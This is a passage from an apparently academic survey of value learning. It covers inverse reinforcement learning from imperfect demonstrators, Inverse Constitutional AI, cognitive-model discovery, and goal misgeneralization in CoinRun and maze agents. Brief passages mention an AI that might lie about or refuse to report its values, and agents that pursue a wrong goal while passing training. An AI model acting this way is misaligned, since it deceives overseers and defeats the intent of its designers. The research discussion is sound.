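The weaker assumption is that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the person did last. By guessing this way, the observer loses at most one unit more than the person does over the whole period. However, the observer cannot learn how the person values the other actions. For example, someone who watches a thriller every night might like nothing else, or might like every genre equally.

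The stronger assumption is that the person follows the random-error formula, using reward estimates that converge on the true rewards. An observer who knows β can then recover each option's value relative to the others from the logarithms of how often the person chooses each one. If the person learns at a typical rate, the observer's average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so halving it takes about four times as many choices. The bound on this error is much looser when the person rarely chooses some of the options.

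An observer learns more from people who sometimes choose worse options, as long as their errors follow a known pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern they assume doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the learner knows a cap on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, but they use no model of how people err. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their caps. Each new demonstrator can rule out more reward functions, even if nobody behaves optimally.

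They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that acted as shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. The error in the table is how far the truly best policy falls short of optimal under the reward the learner chose.

| Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caps on each demonstrator's loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Random-error model | 0.564 | 0.550 |

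The random-error model hardly improved because it gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most demonstrators ignored any given portal. The researchers also trained a small language model on the work of five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the language model rated a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Averaged over different numbers of demonstrators, the rate was 70%, compared with 32% for the random-error model and 50% for a scorer that rated everything equally.

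These demonstrators were ignorant of different things, so together they covered the whole task. If everyone made the same mistake, adding people would help much less. Someone also has to set the caps. If smoking is really worth −2 to the smoker, he loses 1.8 on average by smoking 90% of the time, so the cap has to be at least 1.8 to allow for the true value. But with a cap of 1.8, smoking could be worth anything from −2 to 18 to him. When nobody knows the caps, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance, but this requires a separate way to judge performance.

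### Foresight that varies by situation

How far ahead people plan also depends on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues assume that each person has a single reward function but mixes plans of different depths, in proportions that depend on the current state. They fitted this model to data from 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway.

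| Share of actions predicted correctly | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight that varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying foresight clearly improves on the standard model's predictions of people's actions, although imitation predicts them better still. Value learning depends more on whether the inferred rewards also improved, which the experiment cannot show because nobody knows the participants' true rewards. The average correlation between the two models' inferred rewards was about 0.75 for the crossing task and 0.86 for overtaking, close to the 0.80 and 0.87 between two runs of the new model. The new assumption seems to have mostly changed the account of how people plan, with little effect on the account of what they want.

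The researchers also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire responses. People whose foresight varied more tended to be less anxious, but the relationship was weak and no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for task scores. More impulsive people changed their foresight more when a vehicle was near, but this was clear only in the overtaking task, not the crossing task, and even there repeated training runs gave inconsistent estimates of the change. These measures are too uncertain for a machine to use to identify which of a person's choices were short-sighted.

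### Evolution as a theory of error

None of these models explains why some influences on a choice are wants and others are mistakes. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, thinks evolutionary psychology can. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he proposes defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that people evolved to have. These include preferences that benefit the individual, as well as moral intuitions, such as fairness, that help groups cooperate. He does not expect these preferences to form a complete utility function. They give clear answers to some questions, such as whether an AI should kill everyone, but leave many others open.

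The theory also predicts where people go wrong. Human preferences evolved among hunter-gatherers and should be least reliable where modern life differs most from theirs. Sugar was once scarce and useful, so people evolved to love it, and now some eat enough to become ill. A learner with this theory as its prior would treat a craving as weaker evidence of a person's values if the thing craved was rare or absent in hunter-gatherer life, as the smoker's cigarettes were.

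This is a useful but still imprecise source of hypotheses. Dearnaley says that much of the field consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, and he expects AI systems to do most of the work of improving it. The earlier evidence about genes is a further difficulty, because it suggests that much of what people value comes from learning and culture. Novelty alone is a poor test of error, since contraception and recorded music are also new, and few people regard enjoying them as a malfunction.

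One commenter objected that evolved values conflict with one another and include ambition and a desire for dominance, which would be dangerous in a machine. The commenter added that evolution seems to favour loyalty to one's own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity developed late. Dearnaley answered that his definition includes only values that the great majority of people share. That avoids some of the conflicts, but people may well share a preference for their own group.

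Dearnaley concludes that the theory doesn't settle what a machine should do about sugar. It could respect the craving, serve the preferences people would have if they had evolved for the modern world, or develop better drugs to reduce appetite. He notes that societies usually let people do as they like when little is at stake and apply more pressure as the stakes rise. For serious cases, he suggests the machine should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster.

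### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. Dearnaley says his proposal avoids this problem because it relies only on which moral intuitions people have and why those intuitions evolved. These are factual matters, but a machine that acts on them also needs a goal, which the facts don't supply. Somebody has to decide that it ought to serve people's evolved preferences and treat some of them as errors.

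The same objection applies to every model in this section. Even after people decide that the machine ought to give them what they want, facts about their behaviour don't settle what that is. A complete description of the smoker's behaviour fits both 2.2 and −2, and choosing between them requires deciding whether his impatience is part of what he wants or gets in its way. Hume's point doesn't make value learning impossible, since people can make such decisions and give them to the machine as premises, but better data about behaviour cannot replace those decisions.

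The table lists what each assumption allows a learner to infer if it is true, and the main way it can fail.

| Assumption | What it makes identifiable | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors are random and costly ones are rare | The best policy, if the best action is always the most frequent | Treats regular mistakes as wants |
| People have particular biases that the programmer lists | Preferences, beliefs and strength of bias, but often only as a range | Misses unlisted biases, and someone has to decide what counts as a bias |
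| The planner can be learned from tasks with known rewards, or from people who are nearly optimal | Rewards in new tasks, approximately | Errors in the learned planner can outweigh the benefit |
| Beliefs are accurate, the discount factor is known, and one reward per state is known | All the other rewards | Fits behaviour perfectly even when the known rewards are wrong |
| The person is learning and loses less over time | The best action only | Reveals nothing about how the person values the other options |
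| The person is learning and follows the random-error formula | The relative value of every option | Needs the right β, and is imprecise about options that people rarely choose |
| Each demonstrator's loss is below a known cap | A set of possible rewards that shrinks as informative demonstrators are added | Tight caps can exclude the truth, and loose ones leave too much open |
| Foresight varies by situation, but the reward does not | How far ahead a person plans, approximately | Better predictions may leave the inferred wants unchanged |
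| Values are the preferences that people evolved to have | Widely shared preferences, and situations where they may misfire | Hypotheses are hard to test, and evolution does not determine which preferences a machine should serve |

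## Inducing rules from stated judgements and from text

The smoker could say which of his regular choices are mistakes. If he says that he wants to quit and that each cigarette is a lapse, a learner that treats his statement as true has grounds to choose −2 over 2.2. People often make such remarks in conversation and in print, so a learner that uses judgements and writing as well as acts can take many of its normative assumptions from the people it studies.

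### Labelling examples of wants and mistakes

Steven Byrnes suggested a way to do this in an online exchange with Armstrong. A machine would first build a predictive model of people that has no labels for wants, beliefs or anything else. People would then label examples within the model as "human motivation", and the machine would form a concept from what the examples have in common.

Byrnes compares this to a first day at a factory. A new worker shadows Alice, who now and then says that the Big Machine is "flooping" and whacks it. Nobody defines the word, but over time the worker notices that a flooping machine tends to make a certain noise, have a loose belt and have a gear out of place. Some cases remain unclear to both of them. Byrnes thinks aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, then "wants to braid their hair", and eventually the general concept of wanting.

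This doesn't require splitting anyone into a planner and a reward function, which Byrnes thinks is a poor description of people. Armstrong pointed out that his own result covers any agent that pursues a reward function, however irrational. Byrnes accepted the correction but thought his proposal still worked. He added that the learner's prior matters less as the number of labels grows, and that with astronomically many labels the learner would only need to look up the answer.

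The 2^−K prior gives a rough estimate of how many labels would be enough. Suppose one explanation treats the commuter's missed exits as mistakes, and another, 20 bits shorter, treats them as something she wants. Both fit her driving equally well. If people's labels are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, each "mistake" label multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by 0.9/0.1 = 9, or about 3.2 bits. Seven such labels would outweigh the 20-bit difference, while a 1,000-bit difference would take 316.

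The 90% figure is itself a normative assumption, since labelling is behaviour too. But it is short and general, and it covers every mistake that people can recognise, whereas a programmer's list of biases covers only those the programmer thought of. Its weakness is that labellers' errors may not be independent. If most people share the same wrong theory about why drivers miss exits, the seventh label adds very little to the first.

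### How people learn moral trade-offs from one another

Children also have to infer values from what other people do and say. Adults rarely teach them general principles, so they mostly see particular decisions, praise and punishment. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes a model of how children might learn principles from these examples that they can apply to people they have never met.

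In the model, each person *i* gets some welfare *R*ᵢ from an outcome and can also care about how well the outcome suits others. A simple way to write this is

$$U_i(s) = R_i(s) + \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_{ij}\, U_j(s)$$

where α_ij is how much *i* cares about *j*. A child could never learn a separate number for every pair of people. The model therefore derives these numbers from a few abstract principles, such as giving priority to relatives or to one's own group, and treats a moral theory as a set of weights on those principles.

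Suppose a girl sees her mother spend three hours to save an uncle five hours of work, then refuse to spend one hour to save a stranger five. If only the time matters, her mother values an hour of the uncle's time at no less than 0.6 of her own, and an hour of the stranger's at less than 0.2. The girl can treat this as evidence about how her mother weighs relatives and strangers in general, and about how the people around her do. She can then use these two observations to predict how her mother would treat a cousin. To generalize in this way, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use hierarchical Bayesian inference, which pools sparse evidence from many situations.

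The girl also has to choose her own weights, and the model gives her two motives for doing so. She wants to adopt the values of the people she values, and to make her principles fit her feelings about particular people. If she becomes close to someone from a group she had given little weight, she may raise the weight of the whole group. Copying other people's values would only average the values a society already has, so the researchers suggest that the second motive helps explain rapid changes in values, such as those in attitudes to same-sex marriage.

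Simulations of the model show how it behaves, but not that children learn this way. Like the driving examples, the model starts with a good deal of built-in knowledge, since the child already has the principles and the inclination to care about others, and only has to learn the weights. If the second motive is real, a machine also has to allow for the labels changing, because one new friendship could alter what someone counts as a mistake.

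*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to machines. People name the relevant values, and the system learns how well each outcome serves each value and how much weight each agent gives each value. In a simulated road network modelled on Shanghai's, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is usually also the most comfortable, a driver's choice of that route reveals little about whether the driver cares about speed or comfort.

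### Inverse Constitutional AI

Other systems start without a list of values and write one. In constitutional AI, developers give a language model a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model uses it to judge which of two responses is better. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this. They start with people's choices between pairs of responses and look for the constitution *c* that solves

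$$\arg\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\left(p_o,\, p_M(c)\right) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here *p*ₒ is the set of people's choices, *p*_M(*c*) is the set of choices that a language model *M* makes when it follows *c*, and *n* is the largest number of principles allowed. This resembles the two-part code, except that it fixes a maximum length for the rules and then minimises the exceptions. The algorithm has five steps:

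1. A language model sees one pair of responses and the person's choice, and proposes rules of up to ten words that might explain it. One prompt asks for rules that select bad features, because a single prompt rarely produced both favourable and unfavourable rules.
2. A second model turns each rule into a list of numbers, and the algorithm groups rules whose numbers are similar.
3. The algorithm picks one rule at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
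4. For every pair, a language model decides which response each rule favours, or that the rule does not apply. The algorithm compares these votes with the people's choices.
5. The algorithm discards rules that don't help and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, typically five.

The table compares a language model that follows the resulting rules with the same model choosing without them. Guessing would score 50%. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, except in the first row, where it was the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

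| Choices to reconstruct | With the induced rules | Without rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs and green over blue | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| AlpacaEval, a standard set of human preferences | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| AlpacaEval with every choice reversed | 66.4% | 26.9% |
| People from one region, who favoured a particular chatbot | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| People from another region, who disliked a particular chatbot | 61.5% | 57.1% |

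For AlpacaEval, the algorithm induced the rules from 65 pairs and the researchers tested them on 65 others. For the other rows, the researchers tested the rules on the same choices that produced them, so those scores are probably too high.

GPT-4o had already learned what people ordinarily prefer, so the rules had little to add on the original AlpacaEval choices, and they lowered its score by four points. Findeis and colleagues think the model may have focused on the short list of rules where its own judgement was subtler. The reversed choices are a better test of whether the rules contain information, and there the rules helped a great deal. However, reversing GPT-4o's own verdicts scored 72.3%, so the short rule "pick the response you would normally reject" would have beaten the constitution. The algorithm probably missed this rule because it looks for reasons one pair at a time.

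The regional results suggest that the rules can capture real differences between groups. The first group's rules favoured concise answers, while the second group's often favoured more detailed ones, and neither list worked on the other group's choices.

The method works mainly because it tests and filters the proposed rules. When the researchers selected from those rules at random instead, agreement fell from 86.7% to 51.7% on the invented tastes and from 66.4% to 40.8% on the reversed choices. A language model asked to explain someone's choice will produce plausible reasons, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did, but many of those reasons don't predict the person's other choices.

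A rule that passes the test may still describe a bias. The researchers checked suspicious rules, including "Select the response that provides a numbered list format", on larger collections. In PRISM, the collection with the regional groups, this rule applied to about 1,326 pairs and matched people's choices in 71.6% of them. By the formula for exceptions in the section on scoring rules, it saves about 180 bits, twice the 90 bits its nine words would take at 10 bits each. In AlpacaEval it matched 73.4% of choices but applied to only about 79 pairs, so it would save 10 bits and not be worth including. Neither result shows whether people want lists or whether lists just make an answer look thorough. Findeis and colleagues warn that their rules only correlate with people's choices and that quite different constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

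### Labelling rules instead of choices

People who can read the rules can at least say which ones they think are mistakes. Movva and colleagues, whose 32 readable features appeared in the section on description length, did this with data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Responses that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often than others, and the winning response was often toxic. The researchers relabelled the harmful examples and reported a 37% gain on a safety test, with no loss of general performance.

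This is like Byrnes's proposal, but with labels on rules. Visitors in the data disliked refusals, and the researchers decided that a model shouldn't learn this dislike from the harmful cases. One label on a rule can replace thousands of labels on individual choices. It can also miss good exceptions, since some of the refusals that people voted against were presumably unnecessary. People also disagree about which rules are mistakes. In another collection, for example, the people judging responses preferred a model that deflected unethical requests.

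Movva and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a scoring rule ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. Their readable features averaged 0.672, while an ordinary, unreadable reward model reached 0.766. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports a smaller loss of accuracy. It divides a reward model into 20 "experts" and describes each by the conversations it handles, such as requests for advice about a personal or professional problem. This is less informative than describing what each expert rewards in those conversations.

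### Short programs for human choices

Psychologists have also begun to automate the search for short rules that explain people's choices in experiments. The main opaque competitor to such rules is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was made by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. On people left out of the training data, Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' handwritten models. It predicted choices better than those models in all but one experiment.

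Centaur predicts better, but its description is much longer. Binz and colleagues report an average difference of 0.13 nats per choice, which is about 0.19 bits, or 2 million bits over all the choices. Training added about 105 million numbers to Llama, which take about 1.7 billion bits to store. Much of that is surely redundant, and a code that learns as it goes would not have to send the numbers at all, but a handwritten formula needs only a few hundred bits. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether predicting behaviour this well shows that Centaur works as people do.

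A large model can still help researchers find a short one. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. Binz and colleagues used a language model from the company DeepSeek to generate an explanation of the choices. The resulting rule was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure that combines misfit with a penalty for adjustable numbers, where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the score to 71.7.

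| Data and measure | Short or readable rules | Opaque model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval, agreement with people | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Seven preference collections, ranking accuracy | 0.672 | 0.766 |
| 160 experiments, loss per choice (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Choosing between two products (lower is better) | 181.7, then 71.7 after revision | 72.5 |

Short rules usually lose some accuracy, but the last row shows that this can be because the right rule hasn't been found yet. Automated searches have already improved on handwritten models. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite small programs and kept those that best predicted how three species learn from rewards. These programs beat the best existing models for all three species. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal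 Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes DataDIVER, a system that explicitly scores programs on simplicity as well as accuracy.

In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) score programs by their misfit plus a penalty for each adjustable number, which is close to a two-part code. In a planning task, the best handwritten model scored 255.2 and their programs averaged about 221, a saving of roughly 24 bits per person. They also found that a program may predict choices well by using outcomes the person had not yet seen, so their system rejects such programs before scoring them.

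These programs mostly describe planners. When a task pays people for winning, researchers already have a good idea of what the participants want, so the program only has to explain how they pursue it. Such tasks are useful for studying mistakes, as they were for Shah's learned planners, but they reveal little about what people want elsewhere.

Puzzles with correct answers have the same advantage. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles in which people infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. A language model made small edits to a program for the correct rule until the program gave the same wrong answer as a person. This worked for 49% of the wrong answers, changing fewer than three lines on average. In the puzzles whose correct programs people had written by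 hand, the mistaken programs were 19% shorter than the correct ones, while a control procedure shortened programs by 5%.

Mistakes can therefore be regular and have short descriptions, which is some evidence against Armstrong and Mindermann's view that biases take many bits to describe. But the search started from the correct rule, and nobody has a correct rule for human values. LeGris and colleagues also found a median of two different programs for each wrong answer they could reproduce, so the rule behind a mistake was often uncertain even when the correct rule was known.

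### What language models know about human values

Rules written in English, like Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rely on concepts that language models have already learned from text. Matthew Barnett thinks the models' success at learning these concepts should weaken an old worry about AI.

The worry was that human values are so complex that people would struggle to specify the function Barnett described, which gives the value of any outcome. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he adds that an AI that merely understood values might not provide such a function, because it could lie or refuse to answer. One participant in the debate summarised Barnett's reply as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what is good. In the notation of the section on description length, *K(V)* may be large, but a language model makes *K(V|W)* small.

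The historical record doesn't entirely support Yudkowsky's reply that getting an AI to grasp values was never the hard part. In 2008 he wrote that the real problem was communication, because no training data could fully mark the boundaries of a category like "good". This sounds like a prediction that machines would struggle to learn the concept from examples. A defender read it instead as a warning that by the time a machine like Hibbard's understood what its makers had meant, it would already be pursuing the wrong goal and would have no reason to care. The defender also conceded that Yudkowsky, like most people, was probably surprised by how well the models of 2022 learned fuzzy human concepts.

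Soares replied more specifically that the hard part of specifying values is singling out something that remains good when a powerful system pursues it as far as it can. He never thought the hard part was answering everyday questions, such as what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. GPT-4 can correctly answer that someone should call an ambulance. Soares thinks even the hard part of specifying values is less than a fifth of the alignment problem.

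Another commenter thought that by "human values" Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked what they value or what they would do, while MIRI's researchers meant what people would value after learning more and reflecting for a long time. In the comments on his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky had made the related point that a machine that models people will naturally learn which things they approve of, but that category includes successful bribes and deceptions. The machine has no examples of what people would approve of after long reflection, because they never get to reflect for that long.

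The experiments in this section support Barnett on the first meaning. Without any rules, GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the majority choices in AlpacaEval. Before it was trained on psychological experiments, Llama predicted people's choices almost as well as the handwritten models, with a loss of 0.58 against 0.56. But GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the two regional groups, which the researchers had picked for their unusual preferences. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. However, a model can predict what people prefer on average without being able to predict what a particular person prefers. Agreement with ordinary judgements also does not test Soares's problem.

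In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also says that GPT-4 probably does more than predict moral judgements. He considers it logically possible that the model understands morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises naturally.

### What stated judgements inherit from poor introspection

People can label a mistake only if they notice it. The shoppers who denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings would not have labelled its influence a bias, so a machine that relied on their labels would have missed it too. A language model trained on what people write about themselves may learn the same false explanations, and more text will not correct them if most writers share them.

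Explanations of single choices contain some information. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written explanations with features their system had found without seeing the explanations. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that pair of responses, while 33% matched at least one of four random inactive features. The rest may have failed to match because people introspected poorly, because the explanations were brief, or because the system missed some features.

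People may also misreport values they know they have. One participant in the debate about language models argued that people's statements are easier to fake than the motives behind their actions, so predicting what people say about values could make them look better than they are. In one of the collections that Movva and colleagues studied, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than others. People who voted against those responses might still say they care about the environment, and they might be right, since someone can value sustainability without wanting advice about it when planning a holiday.

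A learner could use such conflicts by showing people the rules it has induced from their choices. Someone who had never noticed that she favours long answers could then say whether she wants to. This takes less introspection, because she only has to judge an influence the learner has already found. But her answer would not be completely reliable either. In Hall, Johansson and Strandberg's experiment, people defended moral opinions they had never held after a trick made those opinions appear to be their own. Someone who hears that she prefers long answers may likewise invent good reasons for that preference.

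## Applying the learned rules to new situations and testing them

Someone who approves a rule learned from her choices is probably thinking of familiar cases. The learner will also have to apply the rule in situations nobody has met before, where even a rule that fits her past choices perfectly can go wrong. The learner may have generalised from the wrong feature, a concept in the rule may no longer match anything in the learner's model of the world, or something people care about may never have varied in the data.

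### The smiling-faces dispute

Hibbard's proposal to build a machine around the happiness recogniser from the first section led to a long argument about wrong generalisation. Yudkowsky objected early on that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy such a machine (quoted in Hibbard's 2003 e-mail *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

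Hibbard answered in the e-mail *Re: Two draft papers* (June 2006) that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), on his website, he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

In a reply under the same subject line (2006), Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as the user wants. Any computer can tell a smiley from a photograph of a smiling person, because the pixels differ. But nothing in either picture marks it as an example of happiness. *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a parable whose source Yudkowsky never found. A network trained to detect camouflaged tanks passes a test on photographs that the researchers held back, but it fails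 on new ones because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and it had learned to detect clouds. In the e-mail, Yudkowsky also imagines the reverse, in which someone who wants a cloud detector uses the same photographs and labels but gets a tank detector.

By the essay's count, there are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each concept is one way of sorting them into examples and non-examples, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the concepts that remain, so a learner with no preference among concepts would have to see every possible image.

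Sometimes the labels don't contain the answer to a new case. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American whose severe brain damage led to a dispute over whether to end her life support. A machine trained only on examples of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not settle that question, because nobody there was on life support and the considerations it raises had not affected the labels.

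Hibbard (2012) concedes a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He says the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejects the smiley-face argument, though he calls it moot. Soares therefore gives the wrong impression when, discussing the animatronic figures, he reports that Hibbard acknowledged "this flaw".

Hibbard was right that better recognition could handle the smiley example, and current language models have learned enough about ordinary concepts to distinguish a smiley from a happy person. But he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent learner would learn the concept he had in mind, and nothing in his proposal ensured this. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the labels allow the wrong concept, but not that a learner would learn it.

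### Learned goals in new settings

Experiments with simple agents show that learners often choose the wrong concept. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

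*CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It was collecting most of these coins in passing. More varied training can fix the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

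Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much training mazes must vary for a simulated mouse to learn the intended goal. The mouse was trained to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, it learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. In a similar task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of the mazes was enough.

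Their first theorem explains why rare exceptions may not help. Suppose the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, a fraction α of the training mazes separate the two goals, and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average, so it can pass as fully trained whenever

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

If 1% of the mazes separate the goals and training tolerates a shortfall of 2%, nothing forces the mouse to learn about cheese.

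The researchers then used a second program to pick mazes in which the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. With this program, the mouse learned to find the cheese even though the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the original mazes. But the method has to estimate the best possible score, and in a harder task with keys and chests, one version estimated it badly and did worse than standard training.

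Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what wrong goals look like. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with a second target in a later stage of training, and then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. The agents' choices were surprisingly coherent. Using a single score for each object for each agent, the researchers could predict with 89.73% accuracy which object in an unseen pair the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, though the reward had not favoured either, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. What the agents pursued depended on the type of network and the history of training as well as the reward.

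These agents were small and learned from rewards, not by observing people. However, a learner that watched a person play CoinRun with the coin always at the right would face the same ambiguity. Coherent choices would not show that it had resolved the ambiguity correctly, since Brown and Young's agents chose coherently even though nobody had taught them how to choose between two objects.

### When a concept loses its object

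A learner that generalises correctly can still fail if it later revises its model of the world. Soares imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model of physics. The system then adopts a better model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon in the new model, so every plan scores zero.

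The system would still act, but for absurd reasons. Suppose it assigns the new physics a 99.9% probability and the old physics 0.1%. It would give a plan no credit for making a thousand tonnes of diamond under the new physics. It would choose whichever plan made the most diamond under the old physics, where atoms are basic, though that physics is almost certainly false.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named the problem and proposed a way to translate goals between models. If *U*₀ gives the value of each state in the old model, the value of a state *s* in the new one is

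$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s)\, U_0(s_0)$$

where φ(*s*₀ | *s*) is the extent to which the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *s*₀. A program searches for the correspondence, along with one in the other direction, that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions.

In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four locations, then learns that there are five. It can see when it is at either end, but the middle locations all look the same. The program divided the new middle location almost equally between the two old ones and matched the two ends correctly, so the agent kept its goal of standing at the right end.

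The method would have worked less well for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same correspondence would give the second location a value of 1 and the third a value of 0.503. No fact about the corridor determines whether this is what the original goal meant. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Most people still want diamonds after they learn about protons, and Soares suspects that this is because they think about diamonds at a higher level than atoms. A learner that did the same might keep its goal when its theory of physics changed, but nobody has worked out how to ensure this.

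### Features that never varied

In the CoinRun experiments, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases like this, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

The researchers knew which feature to vary, but designers sometimes don't. Soares describes a case from 2002 in which an evolutionary program had to design a circuit that produced a regular oscillation. On the physical hardware, the program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Its designers had not considered radio signals relevant, so a simulation with only the features they thought important would not have revealed the problem.

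A cautious learner could look for features that never varied and ask people about them, but there are far too many to ask about them all. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking whether people care about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether it matters that happy-looking figures have brains.

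The learner could choose better questions by asking first about the features that its preferred plan would change most. A plan to build animatronic figures would greatly change the size and contents of happy-looking things but hardly affect the wind. The learner would still need to represent the relevant feature. It could ask about brains only if its model distinguished things with brains from things without them. Soares points out that a machine with a detailed model of people might already be able to deduce that they care more about brains than about the wind. The difficulty is getting it to use that knowledge in the right way.

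### Inferring values from other values

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx thinks people make such deductions all the time. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), he writes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He doesn't need to know how the cousin has behaved around scorpions, because a scorpion threatens other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health.

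On this view, many values depend on more basic ones. If *r*(*o*) is how much someone values an outcome *o* for its own sake, its total value to that person is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of *o* on another outcome *x* is the difference it makes to expected value:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \left[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\right] - \left[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\right]$$

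*P* is the person's own estimate of the probabilities, and ¬ means "not".

His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose she thinks vaccination cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and a learner knows that she values the sore arm at −2 points. Staying well counts as 0 and flu as −*F*. The vaccination is then worth 0.06*F* − 2 to her. If she chooses it because she values it, *F* must be at least about 33.

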